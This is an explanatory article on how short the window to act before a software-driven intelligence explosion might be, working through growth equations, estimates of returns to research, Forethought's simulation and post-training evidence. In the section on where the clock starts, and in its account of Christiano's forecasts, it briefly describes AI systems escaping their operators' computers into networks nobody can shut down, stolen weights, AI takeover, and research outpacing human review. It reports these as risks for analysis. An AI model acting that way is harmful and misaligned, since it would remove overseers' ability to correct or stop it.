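# Could the Window to Act Before Runaway AI Progress Be Only Weeks or Months?

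## What is the window, and who says it could be short?

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical acceleration of progress in artificial intelligence, in which AI systems take over the research that produces better AI systems and advances that would otherwise take years arrive within months or less. I. J. Good, a British mathematician, named the idea in 1965, but until recently mostly philosophers and forecasters discussed it. In September 2026, Chan, Winter and colleagues argued in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that policymakers should urgently prepare for one. They call the evidence preliminary, but write that once an intelligence explosion begins, "the window for action may close". The paper's 22 authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, two of the companies that could start the process, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua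 Bengio, whose work on neural networks underlies today's systems.

The length of that window is a separate question from whether the explosion happens. Some researchers think governments, companies and the public would have only months, or even weeks, to respond, while others expect years. Much of the disagreement is about when to start counting.

### How AI systems improve, and how they could improve each other

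A system such as ChatGPT or Claude runs on a neural network, which uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, to predict what comes next in a stretch of text. A developer starts with random weights, feeds enormous quantities of text through the network on many thousands of chips, and adjusts the weights a little each time to improve the predictions. This computation is called a training run, and it produces a base model. Training runs for the most advanced models can currently take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues.

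A base model is good at continuing text but not yet much use as an assistant, so the developer adds skills by training the same model further, a stage called post-training. Much of this is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, such as a maths problem or a programming job, an automatic check scores the attempt, and the training strengthens whatever led to high scores. The developer then runs the model, which is called inference. Every running copy occupies chips, so inference compute (the computing power available for running models) limits how many copies can work at once. Copies usually run in a harness, the software that gives a model its tools, memory and instructions.

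*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research group Forethought, gives rough growth rates for these ingredients as of March 2025. The computation used in the largest training runs was growing about 4.5-fold a year, and better algorithms were cutting the computation needed for a given level of performance about threefold a year. Together, these gave a more than tenfold yearly gain in effective training compute. Post-training, prompting and harnesses added perhaps another factor of three, according to an informal estimate by Anthropic. All of these gains except the 4.5-fold growth in computation come from research, which AI might take over.

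In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner says that AI researchers read the literature, come up with ideas, write code for experiments to test them, interpret the results, and repeat. Some of the field's biggest advances were small tricks, such as adding a normalisation step or an extra connection between layers, or fixing a bug in an earlier analysis of how performance scales. All of this work happens on computers, so a machine that could do it would need chips to run the experiments on, but no hands or laboratory.

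In this loop, AI systems that get better at research enlarge the effective research workforce of the company that runs them, and that workforce then builds better AI systems, which enlarge it again. Chan and colleagues point out that older technologies have similar loops. Better chips, for example, power better chip-design tools. AI would differ in the share of the work that machines do. While people still do most of the research, a better model speeds up only a small part of it. At full automation, when AI systems can do all AI research without human labour, each improvement speeds up the whole process. In his newsletter *Import AI 458* in May 2026, Clark described the starting point as an AI system "smart enough to develop its own successor".

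The argument for a short window is mainly about software. A company can use a better model in its own research almost immediately, whereas more and better chips depend on factories and data centres that take years to build. The term "software-driven intelligence explosion" refers to runaway progress that comes from better software alone, while the stock of chips stays roughly fixed. It could still stall, because ideas may get harder to find, compute and data may run short, some research tasks may be hard to automate, and some steps, mainly training runs, take a fixed amount of time however clever the researchers are.

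### Where the clock starts

The window is the time between the first evidence that would justify acting and the point after which action can no longer change the course of AI progress. Both ends are harder to identify than they sound.

When the window opens depends on how much evidence people demand and who gets to see it. Several events could close it. AI systems might spread beyond their operators' computers and form networks that nobody can shut down. A company or state might gain such a lead that courts, legislatures and rivals can no longer check it. Theft could also close the window. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, argued in his interview with Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, that the leading companies' security is too weak to keep a very powerful system from leaking. If someone steals the system halfway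 through the intelligence explosion, the explosion will continue elsewhere even if the developer stops.

Any of these events could happen before AI surpasses people at everything. But Chan and colleagues allow that AI could become superhuman in narrow fields such as mathematics or hacking long before it becomes superhuman in general, which would give society more time.

Whether the window is long enough also depends on the action. A company can halt its own training run well within six months. Legal and institutional safeguards can take years to establish, so six months is far too short for legislation unless someone drafted it beforehand.

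The following timeline shows how much the length of the window depends on its starting point. The events are hypothetical and the dates are invented, except for the 13-month gap between the first two rows.

| Month | Event | Time left to act |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | AI progress inside a company measurably speeds up | 30 months |
| 13 | An outside body publishes the measurement | 17 months |
| 24 | The company reaches full automation | 6 months |
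| 30 | Action can no longer change the course | none |

The 13 months have a real counterpart. METR, a non-profit organisation that measures AI capabilities, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November 2026. Its central estimate, as reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, was that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had been growing 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The speed-up was therefore about a year old when outsiders first read METR's measurement of it. Secrecy does not account for the whole delay, because it takes months of data to tell a change in a trend from noise.

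People who agree about every event in the table can still disagree about how long the window is, because it lasts two and a half years if they count from the first row but six months if they count from full automation.

### How long would the explosion last?

Good's original passage, which Aschenbrenner quotes, gives no time span. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design better machines, and people would fall far behind. The first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make". Good's word "explosion" described accelerating progress, which could take a week or a century.

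In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked how long it would take to get from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond people in nearly every field. He sorted the possible answers into three classes. A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. Most of the current argument is about durations within his moderate class. Bostrom starts counting at human-level AI, which can presumably already do AI research, so any warning time from earlier stages would be in addition to his figures.

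Eliezer Yudkowsky, who did more than anyone to spread the idea of a very fast takeoff, said in a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson that it would take weeks or hours, not years or decades. He compared it to a nuclear chain reaction. Little happens in a nuclear pile while each fission triggers, on average, slightly less than one more, but the reaction runs away once the average passes one. A machine that rewrites itself might cross a similar threshold, with each improvement leading to more than one further improvement, at electronic speed. Yudkowsky was picturing a program that edits its own code, whereas today's systems are produced by training runs that last months. Anyone applying his estimate to them would first have to show that those months can be eliminated.

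Working from the technology of 2024, Aschenbrenner estimated that algorithmic efficiency was improving by about half an order of magnitude a year, or five orders of magnitude (a factor of 100,000) over a decade. He suggested that about 100 million automated researchers could make a decade of this progress in a year or less. He considered this tenfold speedup conservative, given perhaps a million times the research effort. He assumed the speedup would be much smaller than the increase in effort because computing power for testing ideas would be scarce, and he ruled out an overnight explosion for the same reason. He expected the transition from artificial general intelligence, or AGI (AI about as capable as expert people), to superintelligence to take perhaps less than a year.

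In his longer forecast, early versions of the automated researcher appear in 2026 or 2027, removing the last obstacles to full automation takes another year or two, the tenfold pace arrives by 2028, and superintelligence follows by the end of the decade. The window is then under a year if counted from AGI, and about three years if counted from the first systems that clearly foreshadow it.

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published in April 2025, tells a similar story month by month. In the scenario, a "superhuman coder" arrives in early 2027 and superintelligence around the end of the same year. The story splits into two endings depending on whether the leading company slows down, and only months pass between the superhuman coder's arrival and that decision. Dwarkesh Patel discusses this "mid-2027 branch point" with two of the authors in his interview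 *2027 Intelligence Explosion*. However, the authors regard their predictions beyond 2026 as quite speculative, according to a summary in the course notes *CS 2881r Week 6 Recursive Self-Improvement*.

### Compressed progress is a different claim

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* is about how much change would fit into a given stretch of time. It argues that AI able to stand in for human researchers would drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. It illustrates this with a thought experiment in which everything since 1925 happens ten times as fast. The first atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months after the Manhattan Project starts, and the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. The people making the decisions do not speed up, so it is as if the century had unfolded at its normal pace while everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a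 day.

This claim is about how fast events move once they are under way, and it leaves open how much notice anyone gets. A society could see a compressed decade coming five years ahead, or get no notice of a much milder acceleration if the only people who could measure it kept quiet. But compression makes delay matter more. At ten times the normal pace, twenty years' worth of technological change would happen during the two years a law might take to pass.

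On Chan and colleagues' central assumptions, AI progress would be ten times as fast about a year and a half after full automation, and a year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. The five weeks describe the speed of progress, not the time left to act. The preceding year and a half would itself be time to act, provided somebody outside the company knew that it had begun. Chan and colleagues don't estimate the length of the window, but they write that policymakers must prepare in advance because an explosion would outpace normal policymaking. This suggests that they would rather not count on having any time after an explosion starts.

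### How much time do people say is left?

In September 2026, Geoffrey Hinton spoke at a closed briefing for members of Congress, which Senator Bernie Sanders had called for the 16th (Stan, 2026, *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*). Asked how long lawmakers had to act, Hinton answered, "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year." *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (NDTV Profit, 2026), which relays an NBC News report, also includes his reasons. He told reporters that AI is already designing better AI and that many researchers have cut their forecasts for superintelligence from decades to a few years. These reasons explain why he is worried, but not why he estimates one year rather than three.

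Hinton's later statements give different timeframes. He told The Guardian that humanity would find out within the next decade, or perhaps sooner, whether it can manage the risks, as Știrile ProTV reported in *„Nașul inteligenței artificiale”, Geoffrey Hinton*. On 11 November he passed on Christiano's view that an AI takeover could come within 18 months, called it terrifying, and said he would repeat it to a group of government leaders that Friday, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde contre un risque* (2026). That Friday he took part in a session on AI at the European Union leaders' meeting in Dublin, as NTV reported in *Yapay zekanın babasından yeni uyarı* (2026). Because Hinton was passing on Christiano's estimate, his statement is not independent support for it.

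Christiano said in the lectures published in Christiano and Wiblin (2026), *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years and a meaningful risk within six to 12 months. He was speaking for himself and not for OpenAI. He told Patel that the risk over the next year looked more like 10% than 1%, and that superintelligence had perhaps a one-in-three chance of arriving within a year if nobody slows down. On these numbers, the window most likely stays open past next autumn, though a 10% chance that it shuts within a year is easy to misread as a forecast that it is one year long.

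He also acknowledged that any figure expresses someone's subjective opinion. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) notes that in September he had put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three, and that over two months his odds of a sustained acceleration rose from a half to about two thirds. By changing his estimates this much in a single autumn, he is responding closely to the news. He may be right to do so, but it is a reason not to rely on any one estimate.

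The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Timelines are getting crazy short* (2026), now also thinks that transformative events may well happen "within months rather than years". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wrote that naive extrapolation from METR's findings puts full recursive self-improvement, the closed loop, less than a year away. Both forecasts concern when something will begin or happen, not how long the explosion itself would last. By contrast, the philosopher Toby Ord judged transformative AI likely to be a decade away and thought self-improvement might not even work. He said this in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview recorded in July, four months before METR published.

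Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares decline to say when dangerous AI will be developed. In *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they compare themselves to Leo Szilard, who could warn in 1939 that an atomic bomb was possible but could not have said what year it would be ready. "It's not clear how much more warning we're ever going to get," they write, and they see a strong chance that nobody will know until it is too late for international action. If they are right, people who wait for clearer evidence may never get it.

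In 2008, Yudkowsky gave a timescale of weeks, and Bostrom's fast takeoff is shorter still. Aschenbrenner, *AI 2027*, Häggström and Christiano give timescales of months or about a year. Chan and colleagues write "months or less", which could include weeks, but they are describing how far progress might be compressed. None of the 2026 forecasts puts the time between the first public evidence and the point of no return at a few weeks. The window could still be weeks even if the takeoff took longer, as it would be in the timeline above if the outside measurement had appeared in month 29.

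### The four premises

The case for a short window depends on the explosion being fast and on evidence coming late or doing little good. Four premises are meant to support these two claims.

1. AI can improve without long retraining. What matters here is the generation time, the time needed to go once around the loop in which AI improves AI. If every turn required a fresh three-month training run, only four turns in sequence would fit into a year, no matter how brilliant the automated researchers were. Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), shows that the most extreme kind of growth, the kind that heads for infinity at a definite date, is impossible unless the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero. The premise is that post-training and better harnesses can do much of the work that new base models do now.

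2. Existing chips can run vast numbers of AI researchers. This takes away the wait for new hardware and new staff. Leading companies employ thousands of researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that one company's present computing power could sustain the equivalent of at least millions, if expert-level systems cost about as much to run as today's do. The workforce would then jump within days of the first good enough model, where a human profession needs decades to grow.

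3. The work can go on inside a company, without outside data or scrutiny. There are really two claims here. If experiments on the company's own computers provide all the feedback the loop needs, then it never has to wait for customers, clinical trials or factories. And if nobody outside can see the experiments, the window opens late, because the evidence that would justify acting sits on private servers. METR had unusual access to Anthropic, and METR still reports that the company redacted a majority of the evidence it had found most informative.

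4. Automated research can outpace human review. This one brings the closing forward. The people best placed to stop a dangerous project are those running it, and they can only use that power if they understand what their systems are doing. Christiano expects large parts of AI development to become "extremely hard" for people to follow before long, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), which would leave people relying on AI to check AI.

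Even if all four are true, the window could still be long. A huge, fast and secret workforce might use up the easy ideas sooner than it gets better at finding hard ones, and progress would then jump once and slow down. The argument therefore also depends on returns to research effort being high enough that each round of improvement makes the next one come sooner.

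## How fast would progress accelerate once AI does the research?

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, use a toy model to compare an AI workforce that grows more slowly than the difficulty of finding ideas with one that grows faster. The model starts with one AI researcher, which runs on a fixed stock of chips and writes one paper a month. Doubling the software's efficiency takes two papers' worth of ideas, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, two researchers need three months for the first and four researchers need four and a half months for the second. The workforce keeps growing, but each doubling takes longer than the last, which Eth and Davidson call a fizzle.

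If each doubling instead takes only one and a half times as many papers as the last (two, then three, then four and a half), the doublings last 2 months, 1.5 months and just over 1.1 months. Infinitely many of them would take only eight months in total, so in theory the workforce becomes infinite by then. The tipping point between the two cases comes when each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the last, so that every doubling takes the same amount of time.

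### The feedback equation

Economists model the effect of research on growth with an equation of the same kind, which goes back to work by Charles Jones in 1995. In the version that Chan and colleagues apply to AI,

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is software quality, dA/dt is the speed at which it rises, and E is the effective amount of research labour. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much extra researchers speed up progress. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is below 1, the gain is smaller because they partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find.

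Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, A^(−β) × E^λ. With constant labour, this rate falls as the software improves, so a company that wants steady growth has to keep adding researchers.

Full automation removes the need to hire. Once AI does all the research, labour grows in proportion to software quality, so E = kA for some constant k. This is easiest to see when all the improvement is in inference efficiency, because software that needs half the computing power per copy lets the same chips run twice as many researchers. If the systems become more capable instead of cheaper to run, Chan and colleagues assume that the effective number of researchers still rises in proportion, an assumption they call potentially questionable. Putting kA in place of E gives

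growth rate of A = c × A^(λ−β)

where c is another constant. If λ is larger than β, better software makes software improve faster, and progress accelerates. Researchers usually write this condition as r > 1, where r = λ/β is the returns to research effort: the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. In the toy model, r works out at about 0.6 in the fizzle and 1.7 in the explosion.

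In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord uses r for a different quantity, the whole exponent of A in the combined equation, 1 + λ − β. Ord's r exceeds 1 exactly when λ/β does, so either one shows whether progress accelerates, but their values otherwise differ. For example, if λ is 0.3 and β is 0.25, λ/β is 1.2 but Ord's r is 1.05.

Using a single r may also hide a bottleneck. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) splits r into efficiency returns and capability returns. In that model, an explosion requires both to exceed 1, so high returns of one kind can't make up for low returns of the other.

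### How large is r?

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They compared how fast each kind of software became more efficient with how fast the research effort behind it grew. Since nobody has good records of research effort, they counted published papers instead.

The central estimates for the three subfields lie between 1.2 and 1.9, with language models the highest. The 90% interval for language models is 1.07 to 3.21, entirely above the threshold of 1. The intervals for the other two subfields both start below 1, and one of them runs from 0.38 to 2.71. On these figures, acceleration looks more likely than not, though it remains quite possible that progress would fizzle out.

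Counting papers on language models is a poor measure of research effort because it leaves out work done in other fields. Residual connections, a way of linking the layers of a network, came from computer vision, for example. So Ho and Whitfill tried a second measure, the growth of OpenAI's staff and computing budget from 2022 to 2025. Staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and spending on computing power about 3.7-fold, while training efficiency improved about threefold. They give computing power two thirds of the weight, in line with its share of research spending. If labour has the remaining third, r is about 0.96, just under the threshold. This measure also leaves out outside work, because OpenAI draws on ideas from universities. If academic research has grown more slowly than OpenAI's, including it would raise r.

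There are other reasons to think that the true value is higher:

- Most estimates cover only the training of base models and leave out gains from post-training and harnesses.
- A more capable researcher may be worth more than any number of mediocre ones. In that case, counting capability gains as if they merely added researchers understates their effect.

And there are reasons to think that it is lower:

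- Computing power grew rapidly throughout the period, and some of what looks like better software may have depended on it. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains at high training compute but relatively small ones at low compute.
- Researchers may have been picking the easy discoveries at each new scale of hardware. With a fixed stock of chips, they would get no new scales to explore.
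- Experiments need chips too. Ho and Whitfill calculate that with a fixed supply, all their estimates could fall to a third of their value, which is below 1, although Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, got opposite answers from two models about whether labour can replace computing power.

Existing estimates of r for AI research are based on the compute needed to train a model, but the size of an automated workforce depends most directly on the compute needed to run one. Nobody knows whether the returns to research are similar for both.

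Eth and Davidson looked at a wider range of software. The central estimates of r they collected run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles, with 1.4 for image recognition, which they consider the most relevant. After allowing for post-training and capability gains, they put r at roughly 1 to 4, then lowered this to between 0.5 and 2 because the supply of chips would stay fixed. They take an explosion seriously, but at the low end of their range progress would slow down instead of accelerating.

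### Seventeen months to a tenfold pace

Chan and colleagues' figure of about a year and a half for a tenfold acceleration comes from a calculation in their supplement. They average Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for the three subfields, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. When software quality doubles, so does the automated workforce, which by itself would make growth about 2.6 times as fast. But ideas also become harder to find, which slows growth by a factor of about two. Together, these effects make growth 1.31 times as fast, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before.

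For the first doubling they use 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements alone currently take to double training efficiency. The following doublings last 3.4 months, 2.6, 2.0, 1.5, 1.1, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5. It takes about 8.5 doublings for the pace to rise tenfold. Chan and colleagues round this up to nine, which together last

4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

Almost half of that time passes during the first two doublings, while the pace is still less than twice today's. In the equation, software quality becomes infinite less than two months after the tenfold mark.

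The infinity can't be literal, because some problems have to be solved in sequence and hardware can only run so fast. Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes in it. He compares the equation to exponential growth, which often describes the start of a process well even though the process later levels off. The equation could similarly be accurate for a while and then fail. But economists have tested it only on growth of a few percent a year, and an intelligence explosion would be far outside that range.

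The 17-month estimate is also much less certain than the calculation suggests. If λ stays at 1.40 and only r changes, progress reaches the tenfold pace after about eight months with r at the top of its interval for language models, and after about five and a half years with r at the bottom. If r is below 1, progress never reaches that pace.

The value of λ is a bigger problem. At 1.40, doubling the number of researchers would more than double the pace, as if researchers only helped each other and never got in each other's way. Ho and Whitfill call exponents above 1 in earlier estimates unrealistic. They say the data are too poor to estimate the individual exponents well, but hope that the overall returns are more reliable. The 17-month calculation needs the individual exponents, because the speed of the acceleration depends on the difference between λ and β, not just their ratio. With the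 same r but a λ of 0.6, which allows for a good deal of duplicated work, reaching the tenfold pace would take about 37 months.

### Why the starting speed matters so much

In Chan and colleagues' calculation, software is still improving at today's pace on the day AI takes over all the research, and progress speeds up only as the software gets better. But if the company's chips can run millions of AI researchers, as the same paper estimates, the pace should jump at full automation, before better software speeds it up further.

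The feedback equation doesn't help estimate the jump, because it puts no limit on how much research can happen in parallel. With λ at 1.40, a workforce a thousand times larger would make progress about 16,000 times faster. In reality, people would still have to wait for experiments to finish. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* discusses an economic formula in which even unlimited AI labour would speed up software progress only about 30-fold, because computing power would be scarce. Eth and Davidson say they can only speculate, but suggest that software might double every month or two after full automation.

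A jump shortens everything that follows, since every later doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time of the one before. With Chan and colleagues' values for λ and β, different starting points give these results:

| First doubling after full automation | Starting pace compared with today | Time for the pace to rise a further tenfold | Length of the ninth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 months | the same | 17 months | 15 days |
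| 1 month | 4.5 times | 3.8 months | 3.4 days |
| 2 weeks | about 10 times | 7.6 weeks | 1.6 days |

Returns to research effort are the same in every row, so only the starting speed determines whether the acceleration takes more than a year, a few months or less than eight weeks. In the last row, the pace is ten times today's on the first day and about a hundred times by the end. Software can't double every day and a half if a training run takes three months, so this row is possible only if the generation time also shrinks.

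A fast start would matter even if r were below 1. Eth and Davidson work through a case in which r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month. The next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Progress is slowing, but the software still improves about 30-fold in a bit under a year, perhaps similar to the yearly improvement in AI today from software and hardware together. This improvement would come when AI was already good enough to do all AI research. If r were 3 instead, the second doubling would take 19 days and the fifth fewer than five, and in theory the whole infinite series of doublings would finish in less than three months.

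So even if diminishing returns prevent an explosion, there may not be plenty of time. The size of the jump matters at least as much as the value of r for predicting the first year after full automation.

### Forethought's simulation

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Houlden, separately estimates the jump, the returns and the room left for improvement. Their simulation begins when a company has AI do all its research. They assume that 30 AI systems replace each human researcher, and that each system is as capable as the researcher but thinks 30 times as fast. This raises research labour 900-fold while the stock of chips stays constant. Each run draws a random value for each parameter from a range.

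The first of the three main parameters is the initial speed-up, which Davidson and Houlden vary between 2 and 32, with a median of 8. This is far below 900 because researchers duplicate each other's work and experiments need chips. In one of their sources, a survey of five AI researchers, the answers imply that software progress would speed up by a factor of about 10 when the researchers estimated the total directly, and about 28 when they estimated its parts separately. A simple economic model gave 15. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median to be conservative, partly because earlier AI systems might already have made the easy improvements. They assume software has recently been doubling every three months, so a speed-up of 8 means the first doubling takes about 11 days.

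Davidson and Houlden's figure of three months is shorter than Chan and colleagues' 4.5 months because the two groups count software doublings differently. Davidson and Houlden say software has doubled when an improvement is as useful as running twice as many copies of the AI. They think doubling training efficiency is worth more than that, because a company can use it to train a smarter model.

They let the second parameter, r, vary between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. To get that median, they started from the estimate of 1.4 for computer vision, doubled it because more efficient training also produces more capable systems, and raised it to 4 to account for improvements in post-training. They then lowered it to 3 because the supply of computing power for experiments would stay constant, to 1.7 because there would be no new hardware scales to explore, and to 1.2 because they expected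 returns to worsen by 2030. Several of these adjustments are rough judgements, and any one of the larger ones could move the result across the threshold.

The last factor is how far software can improve on a given amount of hardware before it reaches its limits. Davidson and Houlden guess that training could become between a million and ten million billion times as efficient after full automation, which is six to 16 years' worth of AI progress at recent rates. They compare AI training with human learning, which they think needs far less computation, and then estimate how much better than a brain a learning system could be. A system could do better because, for example, a brain takes in little data for its size, and much of that data has nothing to do with AI research. They admit that this part involves a fair amount of guesswork. In the simulation, r falls steadily as software improves and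 reaches zero at the limit, so every explosion ends.

With these ranges, there is about a 60% chance that more than three years of overall AI progress, measured at recent rates, fit into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years do. It took three years to get from GPT-2, which could barely stay on topic, to ChatGPT. Davidson and Houlden attribute only half of overall progress to software, so three years of it require six years' worth of software improvements.

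In about 40% of the runs, at least three years of progress fit into some four-month period, and in about 10%, at least ten years do. Of the runs where three years of progress fit into one year, about seven in ten also fit that much into four months. A speed-up big enough to matter would therefore usually be too fast for a response that takes a year to organise.

But in the typical run, most of the speed-up comes from the initial jump. At the median values, each doubling takes about 97% as long as the one before, compared with 76% in Chan and colleagues' calculation. This slight acceleration ends about a sixth of the way to the limit, when r drops below 1. An eightfold speed-up in software amounts to four years of overall progress per year, which is above the three-year mark even without any acceleration. The 60% therefore mostly reflects the guess that automating research would immediately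 make software progress several times faster, and it is not much evidence for a runaway feedback loop.

Ten years of progress in one year is harder to get. The limit on software would have to be more than ten years of progress away, and returns would have to stay high until software got close to it. Davidson and Houlden think it unlikely that both conditions hold. They rule out 30 years of progress in one year unless there is a major change in how AI works. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation, warn about "garbage in, garbage out", and say readers should not trust the exact numbers.

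Some of the simulation's assumptions make the explosion smaller than it might be. For example, the company gets no new chips, although it would probably keep buying them. Other assumptions make the explosion larger, particularly that nobody at the company ever pauses to understand what the AI has done, check that it is safe or deal with legal risks. The simulation therefore shows how fast progress could be if nobody slowed it down, and the odds don't account for how likely people are to pause.

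When Davidson and Houlden made part of each improvement go towards shorter training runs, the odds barely changed. They also replaced the sudden jump with a gradual speed-up, in which AI at first adds only 10% to the usual pace of software progress and then adds more over five years. This raised the chance of ten years of progress in one year from 17% to 32%, and doubled the chance of ten years in four months to 24%. They think the chances rose because the gradual version starts with less advanced software, so they gave it a higher r and more room for improvement.

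They conclude that their main finding survives. That is true of the three-year figure, but the ten-year figure nearly doubled, so it depends heavily on the inputs. The gradual version is still better for people hoping to respond in time. Its peak may be more extreme, but AI research would have been speeding up for five years before the boost from automation was complete.

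## Can AI improve without waiting for new training runs?

Software that doubles in quality every few days is of little use to a company that needs three months to build each new model. For progress to run away within weeks, most of the improvement has to come from changes to a model the company already has. There are four main kinds of change, and some help with the next round of research much sooner than others.

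Making inference more efficient is among the quickest ways to improve AI without a new training run. Engineers can rewrite the low-level programs that run on the chips, or store each of the model's weights with fewer digits (quantisation). The answers stay much the same but take less computing power, so the same chips can run more copies of the model. The extra copies are no more capable than the old ones, but they can start work as soon as engineers have installed and tested the new code, perhaps the same day.

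A better harness can make each copy a better researcher, and it can be ready just as quickly, because changing a harness only means editing ordinary code. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so on a long project the record of its early experiments eventually no longer fits. If the harness makes the model keep notes on what failed, the model is less likely to try the same thing again. A harness can also give the model new tools, or have a second copy check the first one's work.

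Developers can also spend more computing power on each answer, by letting the model reason for longer or by having it write many answers and picking the best. This improves the answers immediately, but computing power also limits how many copies of the model can work at once, and so the size of the automated workforce. If each answer takes ten times as much, a developer can run only a tenth as many copies.

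Continued post-training takes longer, because the developer has to prepare tasks, run the training and test the new version. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts the delay for work such as fine-tuning (brief extra training on selected examples) at days to months, compared with about three months for a new state-of-the-art model.

Post-training can also reduce the number of attempts a model needs to solve a problem. A model might solve a hard programming puzzle only once in a hundred attempts, but a computer can run all hundred programs to see which one works. If the developer trains the model on the programs that worked, it may solve similar puzzles on the first or second attempt, so the developer can use the hundred attempts on harder puzzles. A developer could repeat this many times with one base model, as long as there are puzzles that the model sometimes solves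 and whose solutions a computer can check.

### What a finished model has left to give

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) tried to put such techniques on one scale in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They measured each technique by its compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times as much computing power the original training run would have needed to produce the same improvement. For example, if a technique raises a model's score on a maths test from 40% to 60%, and a model without it needs five times as much training compute to reach 60%, the gain is 5.

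Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own. They worked from published results, and many of their figures are minimums, which they get when a small model with the technique beats a larger model without it. These are five of their estimates:

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of the original training compute | Inference cost afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
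| Teaching a model to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | over 20 on facts, maths and dates | about 0.1% | unchanged |
| Asking the model to reason step by step | over 9 on many benchmarks | none | 10 times |
| A harness in which copies share out subtasks and learn from mistakes | over 10 on a programming benchmark | none | about 80 times |
| Picking the best of 100 answers with a trained checker | over 26 on a maths benchmark | about 0.05% | 200 times |
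| Training on people's instructions and preferences | over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many language benchmarks | about 0.3% | unchanged |

Most of the techniques in the survey improved performance by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and the fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original run. On chips that take three months to train a base model, 1% of the run takes less than a day. Developers have since started to use much longer reinforcement learning runs, so 1% is probably too low for serious post-training today, but the survey shows that a finished model can still be improved a lot.

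The evidence is weaker on how long the improvement could continue. The gains in the table can't simply be multiplied together, because many apply to only one kind of task. For example, training on instructions and preferences greatly improved instruction following but made no difference on many other language tests. Davidson and colleagues write that it is unclear how much total improvement the techniques could provide together. They also found that many techniques start to work only once a model is large enough. If so, new base models create much of the room for improvement that post-training and harnesses then use up.

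If a harness makes the inference for each task 80 times as expensive, the same budget can run only one-eightieth as many automated researchers. Research then goes faster only if one researcher with the harness gets more done than 80 without it.

### The same model in a different harness

A recent example comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve easily. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published two scores for the model on the same day in September. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, and 99.9% in a harness that used OpenAI's features for managing what the model keeps in view during a long task.

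Better software around a model can therefore bring out abilities that don't show up in a plain harness, without further training. But this is one benchmark, and it mainly tests keeping track of a long series of moves, which OpenAI's features help with. A similar change might do much less for a model trying to invent a new training method. And with a score of 99.9%, the benchmark can't show whether a third harness would have been better still.

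### AI agents that train other models

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents can do post-training by themselves. Each agent had a small base model, a target test and ten hours with one high-end chip. The agent had to find training data, write the code and hand in a better model, with no starter code and no help from people. The study used four base models and seven tests, on subjects such as maths, programming and health advice.

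The base models scored 7.5% on average before any further training, and the versions their developers had post-trained scored 51.1%. The best agent in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, raised the base models' average to 23.2%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had released in September 2025, raised it to 9.9%. When Rank and colleagues showed the base models a few solved examples, without training them, the models scored 18.1%, so the agents' training added less than the rise from 7.5% suggests.

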